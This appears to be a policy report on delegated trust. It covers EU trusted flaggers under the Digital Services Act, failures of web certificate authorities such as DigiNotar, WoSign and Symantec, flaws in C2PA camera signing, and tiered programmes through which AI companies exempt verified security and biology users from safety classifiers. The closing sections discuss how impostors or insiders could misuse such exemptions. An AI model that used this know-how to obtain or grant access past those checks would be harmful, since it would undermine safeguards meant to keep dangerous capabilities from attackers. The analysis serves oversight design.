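Anyone can report content they consider illegal, and trusted flaggers use the same reporting system. The Act gives trusted flaggers' notices priority but sets no deadline in hours or days. The priority applies only in the area a flagger is designated for, so a film-industry group designated for copyright gets no priority when it reports hate speech.

An organisation applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act, in the country where it is based. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists three tests:

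- particular expertise in finding and reporting illegal content
- independence from online platforms
- diligence, accuracy and objectivity.

The test requires independence only from platforms, so a body that depends on a government, or on companies that profit from removals, can pass it, though the coordinator may still doubt its objectivity. Once one coordinator grants the status, it applies throughout the EU, so a lenient coordinator can admit a flagger that stricter ones would have refused. Platforms can't ignore that coordinator's decisions, whereas a browser can stop trusting a company that vouches for websites.

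Because the platform still makes the decision, the credential in law gives a flagger speed and nothing more.

Coordinators in 22 countries had designated 90 flaggers by November 6, 2026 (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*). The flaggers include child-protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations and anti-piracy firms. A few are public bodies, such as financial supervisors that report scams, but none is a law enforcement body.

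When there were just over 70 trusted flaggers, they sent about 0.1% of the notices that the largest platforms received, according to a Commission figure cited by Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations. On a platform with 10 million notices a year, that would be 10,000. If 4,000 of those were wrong, the errors would make up only 0.04% of all notices, and an auditor who looked only at the platform's overall error rate would miss the problem. Auditors therefore need to examine flaggers' notices separately.

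### How platforms treat flaggers' notices

For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) emailed all 46 flaggers then registered, in October 2025, and interviewed eight people from seven flagger organisations. Two researchers coded the first interviews independently, and the team grouped the results into six themes. Seven people from five of the organisations then discussed the themes in a workshop, and nobody disputed any of them. The sample is small and self-selected, and the researchers didn't interview platforms or regulators. The study is therefore good evidence of the kinds of problem flaggers meet, but not of how common each one is.

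One organisation spent six to seven months and more than 200 hours of staff time getting trusted flagger status. The status came with no funding, and several organisations fitted flagging around their other work.

The new channel could be slower than the informal one it replaced. One flagger used to email its reports to Meta. Meta's new form accepted only 20 web addresses at a time, so a flagger that found a network of 100 pages would have to file five reports, and the pages might come down in batches. Another flagger described a form that took only 10 addresses, through a link that expired after an hour. Some platforms asked for the same information again and then stopped replying.

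Platforms also judged some notices by the wrong standard. One flagger reported content as illegal under specific laws, and platforms replied that it didn't violate their terms of service, even though content can comply with those terms and still be illegal.

The public record of these decisions looked incomplete. Platforms must send their reasons for removing content to an EU database. One interviewee's organisation had made dozens of reports, but the interviewee thought that fewer than 10 appeared there. Some interviewees suspected that platforms were recording illegal content as a breach of their own terms.

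Participants also disagreed about how to measure priority. Some would count the time to a decision from when they submit a notice, and others from when the platform acknowledges it. If a platform takes five days to acknowledge a notice and one more to decide, the first method gives six days and the second gives one.

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations, a trusted flagger since June 2025, has had mixed results. According to heise's *Digital Services Act*, Instagram, Facebook, Amazon and eBay generally responded to its notices. AliExpress removed nothing after three notices in 2025, although one concerned a children's toy banned from sale in the EU. Facebook took seven days to respond to a notice about a supposed animal sanctuary selling "handmade" cow shoes for €25. The same shoes cost €3 on Temu. The federation has also complained to the German coordinator about Google.

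Three notices are too few to estimate how often AliExpress rejects valid reports. But the toy shows that a platform can fail to act on a correct notice, so a rejection doesn't prove that the flagger was wrong.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

On May 29, 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines for coordinators, platforms and flaggers. It planned to adopt a final version in the second half of the year, but the text was still a draft on November 18. Even the final version won't be legally binding.

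The draft partly fills the gap in the independence test. It tells coordinators to check that an applicant is impartial and free from political or other influence. Money from a platform doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. Authorities that can order platforms to remove content shouldn't become flaggers, because a platform might not be able to tell whether their messages are notices or orders. A department of such an authority could still qualify if it had enough autonomy and couldn't issue orders itself.

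Flaggers must already publish annual reports on their notices and what platforms did about them. The draft's template includes details of each notice, such as the law it relied on and whether the platform disputed it. GNI, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups and academics, also wants flaggers to disclose how they stay independent of law enforcement. It wants platforms to publish the share of notices they reject, with separate figures for government-linked flaggers.

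A platform that receives many inaccurate or poorly supported notices from a flagger must tell the coordinator, which can suspend the flagger while it investigates. The coordinator can revoke the flagger's status only after investigating and giving the flagger a chance to respond. Suspending first limits the damage quickly, and the chance to respond protects flaggers from false complaints. But a platform that removes whatever a flagger reports without checking it won't discover the errors it is supposed to pass on.

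GNI objects that the status lasts indefinitely, even if a flagger's funding or leadership changes. It wants flaggers linked to governments to reapply every two years. Ireland already grants the status for three years at a time, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*. Renewal gives the regulator a regular chance to notice capture, but it would be a heavy burden if it took another 200 hours each time. A short form covering changes in funding, control and accuracy would take much less time.

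### Overclaiming by interested parties

An organisation that benefits from removals has a reason to report doubtful cases as illegal. An anti-piracy firm, for example, might report a critical review for including a film clip, even where the law allows such quotation.

The German digital industry association BVDW (2026) acknowledged the risk of automated or error-prone mass notices, but opposed stricter criteria for commercial applicants and suggested judging them on the quality of their notices. That would be fairer than assuming that charities are accurate and companies are not, provided someone independent measures the quality. Neither BVDW nor GNI cites a case of a designated flagger overclaiming.

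Automation could make the problem worse. Some of the flaggers that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed use AI tools to scan platforms for suspect content, then have people check the results. A tool that wrongly flags one lawful post in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false reports for every million lawful posts it scans. If staff approved those reports without reading them, the platform would be giving priority to an outside classifier's mistakes.

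Limiting flaggers to a field of expertise helps less when the fields are broad. Three of the organisations in the study had registered for more areas than their websites mentioned. France's regulator designated an alcohol and addiction charity under the heading "risk for public security", which could cover far more than alcohol and addiction.

### Political and commercial capture

The current dispute about political capture concerns Frontex, the EU's border agency. On October 27, 2026, the Commission proposed that Frontex monitor social media for content about people-smuggling and other border matters, and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order removals or demand information about users.

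A coalition of 28 rights organisations objected that platforms would treat Frontex's notices as disguised removal orders. The draft guidelines might not prevent this, because they exclude authorities that can issue orders, but Frontex could only request them. Its monitoring would also cover disinformation, much of which is legal. Frontex doesn't have trusted flagger status yet, so the harm remains a prediction.

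GNI points out that a police unit without the power to order removals may still be investigating the people whose posts it reports. A formal order comes with legal safeguards that a notice lacks. Excluding law enforcement from the scheme, as GNI recommends, would stop police from sending notices as trusted flaggers, but they could still use formal orders.

Governments can also put pressure on flaggers. The United States imposed sanctions on two activists from HateAid, a German flagger that deals with online abuse. That pressure would amount to capture only if HateAid changed its reporting to suit the US government.

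Commercial capture could lead to too few reports as well as too many. Some organisations in the study by Sekwenz and colleagues received money from platforms. A flagger that feared losing this money might report less of the illegal content on its funder's platform, and that content would stay up. The study gives no example of this.

### Hijacked flagger accounts

A thief with a flagger's login could send false notices about a critic or competitor, and the platform would consider them first. The draft guidelines recommend two-factor authentication and digital certificates to confirm who sent a notice. BVDW wants platforms to be free to choose their own methods. That is reasonable if the alternatives are at least as secure, but platforms shouldn't be allowed to rely on a password alone.

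The danger is hypothetical so far, but some working practices would make a hijacking easier. At one organisation, whoever has time does the flagging, so several people need access. One platform asked for an employee's personal phone number to set up another flagger's account, which the organisation might have trouble recovering or securing if that employee left. The Commission's public list also gives the flaggers' email addresses, which help platforms but could also help attackers target flaggers with fake login pages.

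### Platforms that remove without checking

All three risks do more damage if platforms accept notices without checking them. *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026), by two free-speech groups, urged the Commission to acknowledge "the risk and evidence" that platforms may examine flaggers' notices less thoroughly, but it didn't identify the evidence.

Platforms have a reason to defer to trusted flaggers, because they can become liable for illegal content if they fail to deal with it after a notice, while wrongly removing one person's post usually has little consequence for them. A hurried reviewer may also assume that an expert organisation has already done the legal analysis.

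The flaggers' accounts suggest the opposite problem, since they describe delays, refusals and silence. But a flagger has no reason to complain about a platform that removes everything the flagger reports. The people who lose their posts might complain, but they may not know that a flagger was involved. The draft recommends that platforms tell them.

One interviewee reported a "very high success rate" for notices about intellectual property, and suggested that such cases are more clear-cut than political content. A high success rate could mean that the notices were accurate or that the platforms removed content without much checking. Unchecked removal is therefore a plausible risk, but there is no documented case of it.

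### The dispute over REspect!

Deference to trusted flaggers matters most when they report political speech. In October 2024 Germany's coordinator designated the country's first trusted flagger, REspect!, a reporting centre run by a youth foundation in Baden-Württemberg. Its fields include illegal speech and online abuse. Critics have called trusted flaggers an "opinion police", and REspect! faced hatred, ridicule and defamation.

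The critics' concern is reasonable. Whether an insult is a crime can depend on context and national law, and a regulator has chosen an organisation whose complaints about such speech get urgent attention. A biased flagger could make enforcement lopsided even if all its notices were correct, by reporting illegal threats from one political camp and ignoring those from another.

Defenders reply that REspect! can't delete anything. Anyone can report the same post, the platform decides whether to remove it, and the user can challenge that decision. Challenges sometimes succeed. One flagger complained to Sekwenz and colleagues that platforms kept restoring large pages it had reported, some after three removals.

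This answers the claim that Article 22 gives flaggers a power to censor, but it doesn't show how much influence they have in practice. If a platform removes nearly everything REspect! reports without checking, REspect! is effectively making the decisions. To find out whether this is happening, an auditor has to measure the flagger's accuracy separately from the platform's response.

### Why a removal rate can't measure accuracy

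Two hypothetical flaggers each send a platform 1,000 notices. Flagger A is right 95% of the time and flagger B is right 60% of the time. The platform removes 90% of the reported items without checking them. It checks the other 10% and always judges them correctly.

| | Flagger A | Flagger B |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal items reported | 950 | 600 |
| Lawful items reported | 50 | 400 |
| Removed without a check | 900 | 900 |
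| Removed after a check | 95 | 60 |
| Removal rate | 99.5% | 96% |
| Lawful items removed | 45 | 360 |

B makes eight times as many mistakes as A, but their removal rates differ by only 3.5 percentage points. If *d* is the share of notices the platform accepts without checking and *a* is the flagger's accuracy, the removal rate is

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *a*

When the platform accepts every notice, *d* is 1 and the removal rate is 100%, however inaccurate the flagger is. The rate can also understate a flagger's accuracy if the platform rejects valid notices, as AliExpress may have done with the toy. Publishing rejection rates, as GNI proposes, would reveal large differences between platforms, but it wouldn't show whether the platform or the flagger was right.

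Blind re-review, which could also test Meta's cross-check decisions, repairs this. For flaggers, it would work as follows:

1. The platform keeps a copy of each reported item and its context, whether or not it removes the item.
2. An independent auditor draws a random sample of the flagger's notices and mixes in ordinary users' notices about the same kind of content.
3. The auditor hides who sent each notice, whether it had priority and what the platform decided.
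4. Two reviewers who know the relevant national law separately judge whether each item is illegal, and a third settles any disagreement.

In a sample of 200 notices from B, the reviewers would find about 120 illegal items and estimate B's accuracy at 60%, give or take about seven percentage points. They would find about 190 in a sample of the same size from A, so the difference would be obvious.

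The auditor can then compare these judgements with the platform's decisions. Of the 80 lawful items in B's sample, the platform would have removed about 72. If it had removed only 16 of 80 similar lawful items reported by ordinary users, B's status as a trusted flagger would be the likely reason for the difference. The coordinator would then have grounds to investigate B and to question the platform about its checks.

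The sample must include items the platform left up, because a sample of removals alone would miss valid notices that the platform rejected. Reviewers can't always work completely blind, since a notice's wording may reveal its sender. Laws on child abuse material also limit who may view or keep copies, so authorised specialists would have to review that material. The cost should be manageable, because trusted flaggers send only a small share of the notices platforms receive.

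To detect political bias, the auditor needs to review a random sample of posts from the flagger's field as well as the flagger's notices, because the notices don't show what the flagger chose not to report. If illegal threats in that sample came equally from two political camps but 90% of the flagger's notices concerned one of them, the coordinator should ask why. The flagger may have a good explanation, such as receiving most of its complaints from people that camp had targeted.

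## Relying on others to vouch: certificate authorities

An operator can let an outside body decide who deserves lenient treatment, as platforms do when they rely on national regulators to choose trusted flaggers. Web browsers have worked this way since the 1990s, automatically accepting websites that companies called certificate authorities vouch for. Attackers have broken into authorities, and some authorities have been careless or dishonest, so browser makers have had to learn how to monitor and remove them.

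### How a browser decides to trust a website

When a customer on café wifi types a bank's address, the reply could come from the bank or from someone who has taken over the network. The browser tells them apart with a certificate, a small file that links the bank's web address to a public key. The bank keeps a matching private key secret. Only someone with the private key can make a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

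1. The bank applies to a certificate authority, which checks that the applicant controls the address, for example by asking it to put a random code on the site.
2. The authority signs a certificate containing the address, the bank's public key and an expiry date.
3. When a customer connects, the bank's server sends the certificate and uses the private key to prove that the certificate is its own.
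4. The browser checks that the signature comes from an authority on its built-in list, known as a root store.

If any check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the site. The authority is the issuer, the website is the holder and the browser is the relying system. The private key provides the binding, as a hardware sign-in key does for a person's account, so a thief who copies only the certificate cannot use it to impersonate the site.

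The weakness is in the last step, where the browser checks that some authority on its list signed the certificate, but not that the bank chose that authority. Even if the bank pays a careful authority for its certificate, a careless one could still give a criminal a certificate in the bank's name. If a browser accepts 100 authorities, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance that at least one has a serious breach that year is about 63%.

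Website owners can publish a record of which authorities may issue certificates for their sites, and authorities have had to check it since 2017. The check prevents honest mistakes, but an intruder inside an authority can skip it.

### DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the government's online services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the investigation by the security firm Fox-IT. The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on June 17, reached its certificate-issuing servers on July 1, and forged the first certificate on July 10. The investigators identified 531 forged certificates, including one that worked for any address ending in google.com, and warned that there might be more.

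DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on July 19, it revealed some of the forgeries. Staff revoked all the ones they found over the next eight days and believed they had contained the problem, but they missed the Google certificate. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticised DigiNotar for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities.

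In August someone used the Google certificate to intercept traffic between Google and users in Iran, which may have exposed their emails and passwords. Browsers that received the certificate checked with DigiNotar whether it was still valid, and these checks came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. That is only a rough count of the victims, since several people can share an address and one person can use several.

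A Gmail user uncovered the attack on August 28 by posting a warning from Chrome on a Google help forum. Chrome had an extra check for Google's sites, so it rejected a certificate that would have passed the standard checks. It would not have warned users about a forged certificate for most other companies' sites.

DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, but it could no longer tell what else the intruder had issued. The intruder had compromised all eight issuing servers and altered the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same machines. Some forgeries might also have looked identical to genuine certificates. As a result, nobody could safely rely on any certificate from those servers, including the genuine ones. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on September 3, most browser makers did the same if they hadn't already, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20.

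An operator that relies on an outside issuer should therefore require the issuer to keep its records of issued credentials on a separate system. If DigiNotar had kept a complete list of its certificates out of the intruder's reach, it could have revoked the forged certificates and perhaps spared its customers harm.

### Certificate Transparency

The DigiNotar attack led engineers to develop Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare is an internet infrastructure company that runs some of the system's public logs. Certificate Transparency doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. It makes the certificate public, so that the owner of the name can find it:

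1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several logs, which separate organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt. The receipt commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the receipts into the certificate and signs it.
4. The browser rejects a certificate without valid receipts, typically from at least two logs.
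5. Website owners, or monitoring services working for them, search the logs for certificates in their names and report any they didn't request.

The logs are append-only, meaning their operators can add entries but can't change or remove them unnoticed. This depends on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string called a hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash.

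Suppose a log organizes four certificates, A, B, C and D, in a hash tree. The log's software hashes each certificate, then hashes A's and B's hashes together to get AB, and C's and D's to get CD. It then hashes AB and CD together to get the root, a single hash for the whole log. The operator signs and publishes the root.

The operator can prove that the log contains A by supplying only B's hash and CD. Anyone can then hash A, combine the result with B's hash to get AB, combine AB with CD, and compare the answer with the published root. The proof stays short as the log grows, because each extra level of the tree adds one hash to the proof but doubles the number of certificates the tree can hold. A log of a billion certificates needs a proof of about 30 hashes.

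If the operator deletes or alters A, the root no longer matches. Adding new certificates legitimately changes the root, and the operator must then supply hashes proving that the new tree still contains the old one. Anyone who saved an old root can therefore detect changes to earlier entries. An operator could still show one version of the log to a victim and another to everyone else, so monitors need to compare the roots they receive.

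A company that grants exemptions could record its approvals in the same kind of log, so that an employee who took a bribe couldn't erase the evidence.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

A log protects people only if someone reads it. Cloudflare runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker with one of these certificates, its private key and the ability to intercept the traffic could have impersonated the service to devices that trusted Fina. Fina was on Microsoft's list of accepted authorities, but not on those of Apple, Mozilla, Chrome or Android.

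Fina said that staff had entered the wrong address during internal tests and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify that the keys were destroyed, but it found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

Fina had put the certificates in the public logs, yet more than 18 months passed between the first certificate and the first public alarm. Cloudflare itself runs a service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates, but the service failed to send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare also requested so many legitimate certificates that its staff couldn't review all the alerts by hand, and it had no adequate filter. Because there were so many alerts, it had left them switched off for some of its own domain names.

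A post about the certificates appeared on the forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025. Cloudflare then mishandled two reports sent through its official channel for security problems. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) publicly described the certificates on September 3, when three were still valid. Cloudflare began investigating that day after its staff saw a message on a public mailing list. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

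The discovery also depended on luck. Browsers require log receipts, but most software that looks up addresses doesn't, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs and that software would still have accepted them.

An operator that logs exempt users' requests could make all these mistakes. It can test its monitoring by planting a harmless false entry in the log and timing how long staff take to notice it.

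### WoSign's concealed purchase of StartCom

Logs show which certificates an authority has issued, but not who owns the authority. *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom* (Markham, 2016) describes what Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found in company registers. In November 2015, the Chinese authority WoSign bought StartCom, an Israeli authority, through a British company it owned via a Hong Kong company. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, became StartCom's sole director.

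Mozilla required authorities to report changes of ownership, but neither company did. When Mozilla asked in February 2016, Wang denied that StartCom's legal ownership had changed. StartCom threatened legal action against a former employee who tried to publicise the purchase. The CA/Browser Forum, the industry's rule-making body, allows affiliated companies only one vote between them. The two companies kept separate votes, though these never decided a ballot.

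After Markham published the findings, Wang replied that the transaction wasn't finished. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* rejects this because a lawyer had confirmed from Israeli records that the purchase was complete on November 1, 2015.

By buying StartCom, WoSign captured a trusted issuer. StartCom kept its name and its place on browsers' lists, so its certificates passed every technical check. But WoSign had replaced StartCom's infrastructure, staff, policies and issuing systems, as Whalley (2016) explained in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* when Google removed both companies from Chrome. The purchase was legal and the records were public, but it was dangerous because WoSign was a bad issuer and had hidden its control of StartCom.

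In 2015, for example, a flaw in WoSign's system let someone who controlled only a personal page on the software site GitHub obtain certificates for GitHub's main address. WoSign revoked the certificates the next day, but it didn't look for other cases and took two months to fix the flaw.

WoSign also backdated certificates. From January 2016 the industry's rules banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated hash function, and browsers were going to reject them. WoSign kept issuing them and dated them December 2015. Three of these certificates contained log receipts from January 2016. Since an authority inserts the receipts before it signs, WoSign must have signed them in January or later. In July 2016 a researcher changed one setting in a request to a StartCom service and received backdated WoSign certificates, which showed that the two companies' systems were by then closely connected.

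An operator can require its issuers to report changes of ownership, but a company that wants to hide one will ignore the rule, so the operator should also check company registers itself, as Mozilla did.

### Removing Symantec

Chrome stopped accepting WoSign and StartCom certificates dated after October 21, 2016. It temporarily accepted some older ones, including those of known customers on an allowlist, so that websites had time to switch to other authorities. Mozilla scheduled the complete removal of both authorities from Firefox for January 2018.

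Symantec was far harder to remove because so many websites used it. In 2015 it admitted issuing 23 test certificates in the names of five organisations, including Google, without their knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reported that Google found several more in the public logs within minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

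New problems came to light in January 2017. By March, Google said, the number of badly issued certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision. Google objected that Symantec's checks were no longer reliable, but did not say that criminals had used any of the certificates.

In January 2015 Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates. It accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox data, though this overstates the share of sites that a ban would break, because busy sites count for more. Google feared that an immediate ban would produce so many warnings that people would learn to ignore them. It proposed to reject older certificates in stages, limit new ones to nine months, and withdraw Symantec's "Extended Validation" status at once. Browsers displayed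 the company's name in the address bar for this higher grade of certificate, so withdrawing the status would reduce misplaced trust without breaking any website.

One website owner, who had already lost StartCom certificates, objected that Google was punishing innocent customers. That objection is fair and a good reason for a slow timetable. Another comment argued that probably no Symantec certificate would ever harm anyone. This argument is weaker, because a false certificate may look harmless until someone uses it, as happened with the false Google certificate in Iran.

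Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the final timetable, which followed months of public debate. Symantec agreed to hand its issuing work to another authority, DigiCert, and later decided to sell it the whole business. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome then withdrew its trust:

- Chrome 65 rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after December 1, 2017.
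- Chrome 66, in April 2018, rejected those issued before June 2016, which were the riskiest.
- Chrome 70, in October 2018, rejected the rest, starting with a small percentage of users and reaching everyone over several weeks.

Many website owners ignored the announcements and replaced their certificates only when test versions of Chrome began to reject them. In October 2018 Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* reported that well over 1% of the million most popular websites still used the old certificates, even though DigiCert was replacing them for free. Mozilla postponed the final step in Firefox and accepted the extra risk to users.

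### Removing Entrust

In June 2024, Google announced that it would remove Entrust from Chrome's list of trusted certificate authorities. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of rule violations and unmet promises to improve, but describes no attack on users. Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. But Google's policy doesn't require proof of harm. An authority stays on the list only if its value to users exceeds the risk of keeping it, and websites had plenty of alternatives to Entrust.

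Chrome rejected Entrust certificates issued after November 11, 2024, but accepted older ones until they expired, so no website had to replace a working certificate early. Certificates could last at most 398 days at the time, so the last of the old ones expired by mid-December 2025. Chrome took the issue dates from the log receipts, so Entrust couldn't have escaped the ban by backdating certificates as WoSign had. Cloudflare reported that Entrust arranged to keep serving its customers with certificates from another authority, SSL.com.

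Google used the same method in 2025 to remove Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Chrome rejects their certificates dated after July 31, 2025.

| Authority | Main grounds for removal | Treatment of existing certificates |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Break-in of unknown extent | Most browsers rejected them within days |
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | Deliberate rule-breaking and a concealed purchase | Some accepted temporarily, then all rejected |
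| Symantec, 2017 | Poor checks and unsupervised partners | Rejected in stages over 2018 |
| Entrust, 2024 | Six years of rule violations | Accepted until they expired |

The Entrust method, which rejects only certificates issued after a cutoff date, suits an issuer that has become unreliable. It would not have helped against DigiNotar, because the certificates already forged would have kept working.

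An operator that exempts security researchers because a single professional body vouches for them could face, on a smaller scale, the problem browsers had with Symantec. If the body began admitting impostors, the operator would have to tolerate them or go back to over-blocking every honest member. Accepting at least two issuers for each kind of user lets honest holders get a credential from another issuer if one is no longer trusted.

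### Expiry as a substitute for revocation

Browser makers also want certificates to expire sooner because revocation works badly. APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains that an authority permanently revokes a certificate by adding it to a signed public list. According to Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, these lists can run to several megabytes. A browser can instead ask the authority about one certificate, but this reveals which site the user is visiting and can delay the page by up to 15 seconds.

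These queries fail so often that browsers accept the certificate when they get no answer. An attacker who can intercept the connection may also be able to block the query, so the check can fail when the user most needs it.

A client can check whether a certificate has expired without querying anyone, because the expiry date is in the certificate. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. If a thief steals a private key at a random point in a certificate's life, half that life remains on average, so the full cut reduces the thief's average time before the certificate expires from 199 days to about 24.

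The drawback is that a website will have to renew its certificate about eight times a year instead of once, which is practical only with automatic renewal. Renewal also protects nobody unless the authority repeats its checks, so the Forum's vote will limit how long an authority can rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls an address, eventually to 10 days.

Even a 47-day lifetime is too long to stop a quick attack. A 47-day certificate forged on July 10, 2011, would have lasted until August 26, by which time the interception in Iran had gone on for weeks. An AI company handles every request itself, so it can withdraw a user's access in its own database without waiting for a credential to expire. It needs short expiry periods mainly for facts it can't observe, such as whether someone still works for a security firm.

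### Signed photographs and the Nikon flaw

Camera makers now use certificates to show where photographs come from. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose signed records are known as content credentials. A camera with a certificate signs each photograph together with details about it. According to Nikon, these can include the camera, the date and time, and the photographer. If someone edits the picture, the signature no longer matches. A platform could use these signatures to exempt news photographs from a classifier that detects AI-generated images.

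Nikon added the feature to its Z6 III camera on August 27, 2025. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way around it, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) recounts. He used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, to make the camera sign a picture from a second camera that had no certificate. He later put an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's file format, and the camera signed that too.

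The signature on the pug image was genuine. It proved that a certified Nikon camera had signed the file and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the camera's sensor had recorded the scene. Even a camera without this flaw could sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen, and a signature on a real photograph doesn't show whether the caption is true.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued for the camera, so honest photographers lost their proof of origin along with Horshack. The pug image still passed in the available checking tools because they didn't check for revocation by default, but it failed when Horshack forced them to check. Cameras that hadn't connected to Nikon's online service could also keep signing new pictures. Horshack thought Nikon had done all it could and asked the developers of one tool to change its default setting.

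In May 2026, Canon launched a C2PA system for news organisations that adds trusted timestamps (Canon, 2026). If a thief steals a camera's key in June, an independent timestamp could let a newspaper keep relying on photographs the camera signed in May. Timestamps would have helped Nikon's customers less, because the flaw was in the first version of the feature and could have affected any picture signed with it.

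A platform that exempts signed photographs should therefore check for itself whether the signing certificate has been revoked. It should skip only the test for AI generation, because a signed picture can still be violent, private or misleading.

### Control of a name and good intentions

An ordinary website certificate shows that the applicant controlled a web address when the authority checked. It is not evidence of how the applicant will behave. Operators of cloned newspaper sites, such as those in the Doppelganger campaign, can get a valid certificate for a lookalike address because they control it.

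Mozilla applied this distinction to WoSign. In June 2016 WoSign issued a certificate for alicdn.com that the owner hadn't requested. The owner confirmed that an attacker had been able to control content on the site. Mozilla decided that WoSign wasn't to blame for issuing the certificate, because the applicant had controlled the address, even though it had no right to.

A certificate authority can use a random code to test in seconds whether someone controls an address. Giving penetration testers exploit code through a trust tier requires judging whether they will use it only on systems whose owners have agreed, which is much harder because no such test exists for intentions.

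Public logs are also less useful for trust tiers. Cloudflare could recognise a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 because it knew which certificates it had requested. Nobody has a comparable way to recognise an approved researcher's harmful request, which may look just like legitimate work. Publishing the names of exempt researchers could attract hijackers, as Meta feared with cross-check.

An AI company could regularly send each security firm a private list of the accounts approved in the firm's name, and the firm could report any it didn't recognise. This would expose an impostor with a forged employment letter, but not a real employee who was selling exploits or a firm whose new owner wanted them.

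## Setting access tiers for AI models: security and biology users

AI companies cannot test an applicant's intentions directly, so they collect indirect evidence and give more access to applicants who supply more of it. Policy researchers call this strategy differential access, and it is meant to help defenders gain more from powerful models than attackers do. Anthropic and OpenAI now run such programmes for security workers and biologists.

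### From known customers to open applications

In May 2025, Anthropic offered the first exemptions from its biological-weapons classifiers only to organisations that had an established relationship with it, could prove they were legitimate, had basic security measures and had a history of following its usage policy. These conditions made impostors unlikely, but they also kept out honest newcomers.

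OpenAI took a broader approach in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for cyber work at the time. The company began a pilot that based access on a user's identity and other signs of trust (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). People who needed more permissive models could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme.

Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release to the public. In April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The first partners included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the partners had found more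 than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations. The total is impressive, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and an ordinary model might have found some of them.

That month Anthropic replaced the preview with Mythos 5, which it described as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. After the US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, it restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Most security workers could not apply for a Mythos model until October 6, when Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them.

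### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The access tiers cover work that the classifiers would otherwise block. Users don't need a credential to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts with Claude.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, imitating real attackers | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
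| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. An organisation also supplies its address and registration number. Applicants must state that their accounts meet certain security standards, which are stricter in higher tiers.

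Red Team Access is for organisations that imitate attackers to test defences. A penetration-testing firm can qualify with one proof in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of work in the past 12 months. A company's own red team must document the company's security programme and the team's skills.

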